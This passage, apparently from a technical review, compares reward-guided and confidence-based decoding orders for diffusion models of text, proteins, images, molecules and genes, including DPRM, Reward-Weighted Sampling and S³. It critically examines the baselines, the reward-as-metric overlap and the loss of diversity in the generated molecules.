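| Confidence | 0.63 |

Favouring uncertain positions isn't enough alone, since that order scored lower than the model's usual one. But the learned rewards account for only a small part of the method's lead. Without them, the method still scored 2.07, and with the wrong rewards in every cell it beat the usual order. Choosing between a random and a confidence-based start made a much larger difference than the learned rewards did.

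The only reward in this experiment was predicted gene activity in a line of liver cells. In the main run, the DPRM version with the best combined score reached only 3.34 on that measure, compared with 4.14 for confidence-based decoding. Its higher combined score came from measures that DPRM wasn't optimising. DPRM with a confidence-based start raised the rewarded measure to 4.30 but had a lower combined score.

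The corresponding control for language covers only 64 problems. With the DMPO-trained model held fixed, random and uncertainty-based orders departed further from left-to-right writing than DPRM did, but were less accurate.

### Where DPRM fails

In a protein model, DPRM changed about 98% of the decisions about which part of the structure to fill next, but the output files for all 163 proteins were identical to those from confidence order. The model's 500-step sampler evidently reaches the same result with either order, so no ordering rule can improve it. The project's code page, *DPRM-DLLM* (DakeBU), listed a 17% reduction in folding error from an earlier version of the controller, but the later paper excludes those runs.

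In an image generator, a reward table from earlier prompts didn't generalize to new ones. Its predictions were less accurate than those made by assuming that order made no difference, and it changed only eight images on 96 new prompts. Bu and colleagues therefore tried five different positions at a single step, completed all five images and chose one using CLIP, a measure of how well an image matches its description. The CLIP score rose from 0.187 to 0.211, but it was also the reward used to choose the image. On a second version of CLIP, not used in the choice, the gain was smaller, from 0.238 to 0.249. The method resembles picking the best of five, because it generates five images where ordinary decoding generates one.

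In a molecule generator, DPRM raised a measure of drug-likeness from 0.64 to 0.74 and made the molecules easier to synthesise. The reward included both properties but not variety. Over the same 1,000 samples, the share of distinct molecules fell from 0.75 to 0.48, so a chemist looking for new candidates might prefer the original output.

Relative percentages can also make the gains look larger than they are. In a model of gene activity in single cells, an 8.3% improvement in recovering active genes is a rise from 1.83% to 1.98%.

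### One reward for all the blanks

*Reward-Weighted Sampling* (Gwak, Jung and colleagues, 2025) also uses reward to change the order in which blanks are filled, but without a table. At each step, LLaDA-8B-Instruct provisionally fills every blank with its likeliest token, and an outside reward model scores the result. The decoder multiplies all of LLaDA's logits, or raw scores, by a single factor that increases with the reward. It then fills the blanks whose tokens have the highest confidence, as usual.

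Multiplying all logits by the same factor has the same effect as changing the temperature. The most likely token in each blank stays the same, but the ranking of the blanks can change. In the earlier Sudoku example, cell A has probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and cell B has one digit at 0.40 and six at 0.10. Cell A has the higher top probability, but a factor of 2 changes the top probabilities to 0.55 for A and 0.73 for B, so the decoder fills B first. A large factor thus moves the decoder towards the margin rule, which favours blanks whose best token has no close rival.

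The reward model therefore only adjusts how strongly the decoder penalises close rivals, without indicating which blank to fill. Gwak and colleagues found that a fixed factor gave most of the same improvement in fluency without any reward, on a task that required four given phrases in each text. Perplexity, where lower means more fluent, was 14.8 with a factor of 1, 11.0 with the best fixed factor, and 10.8 with the worst of the six reward models.

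Their other tests compare the method only with ordinary confidence-based decoding:

- **Preference by reward models.** The reward-weighted answers won 56–61% of comparisons. The same six reward models served for both guidance and evaluation, so the reward was in effect the test score.
- **Preference by GPT-4.1.** In two-turn conversations, the method won 60–65% of comparisons. This judge is independent of the rewards, but the published judging prompt contains only the two answers and not the user's question.
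- **Programming.** On HumanEval, the share of problems solved rose from 17.7% to between 19.5% and 24.4%, depending on the reward model. Unit tests decide this score, so it is the best evidence for the method.

The programming baseline is weak, however. Ni and colleagues measured 40.5% for the same model with low-confidence remasking, filling one blank at a time. Gwak and colleagues fill two at a time, so their method may partly repair damage from faster decoding. Computation was nearly matched, but the reward model added 21–33% to the running time and up to about 15 gigabytes of memory.

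### A hand-written score at equal cost

S³, the search method of Bilal and colleagues, has a better-matched comparison. It keeps four partial answers and generates two continuations of each. The network predicts the finished text for each of the eight, a simple program scores each prediction between 0 and 1, and the decoder resamples four of the eight with weights of exp(score). A continuation that scores 1 is therefore at most 2.7 times as likely to survive as one that scores 0. A majority vote among the four finished answers decides the result.

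The program has no access to the correct answers. In mathematics, it checks whether the text looks like a worked solution, the arithmetic is right, the final figure appears in the working and the text avoids repetition. The model's own confidence counts for a tenth of the score. The program can't detect a wrong method. In the coat problem, "20% of 80 is 16, and 80 + 16 = 96" contains correct arithmetic and leads to the stated result, so it would score about as well as a correct solution.

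Bilal and colleagues compared S³ with a majority vote among eight independent answers from LLaDA-8B-Instruct. The two methods took almost the same time. On MATH-500, for example, S³ ran for 12,413 seconds and the vote for 12,132, while generating one answer per problem took 1,531 seconds. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | One answer | Vote among 8 | S³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 30.2 |
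| GSM8K | 68.2 | 69.6 | 70.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.5 | 49.4 | 49.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 76.1 | 79.3 | 77.9 |

S³ scored 4.6 points higher on MATH-500 than a single answer, but voting alone achieves more than half of that gain. S³ answered ten more problems correctly than voting on MATH-500, about nine more on GSM8K and two more on TruthfulQA, but 17 fewer on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

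The exponential weights seem to matter during generation. When Bilal and colleagues kept the provisional completions but replaced the weighted resampling with uniform pruning, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 30.2% to 26.2%. Picking the highest-scoring of eight finished answers gave 26.4%, which is worse than taking a vote among them. A crude score may be good enough to discard drafts that have clearly failed, but not to choose between two plausible solutions.

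Miles and colleagues reported a much larger gain for reward-guided stitching, but a second, left-to-right model generated the final answers, so their result doesn't settle the question either.

### Left-to-right models

In one direct comparison on left-to-right models, energy-based decoding with a reward model was faster and more accurate than Karan and Du's sampler, which uses only the generating model's probabilities. The reward model had no access to the correct answers, so the reward was separate from the test score.

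Whether reward guidance beats confidence depends on which reward-free method it is compared with. Sharpening the model's probabilities is slow, and a majority vote over its answers is a simpler way to use the information already in the model. In tests by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, majority voting did slightly better than any of the three PRMs they trained on different labels. A reward is more likely to be worth using where voting isn't possible, as in open-ended writing, or where it measures something the base model doesn't already make probable, such as harmlessness or the activity of a gene.
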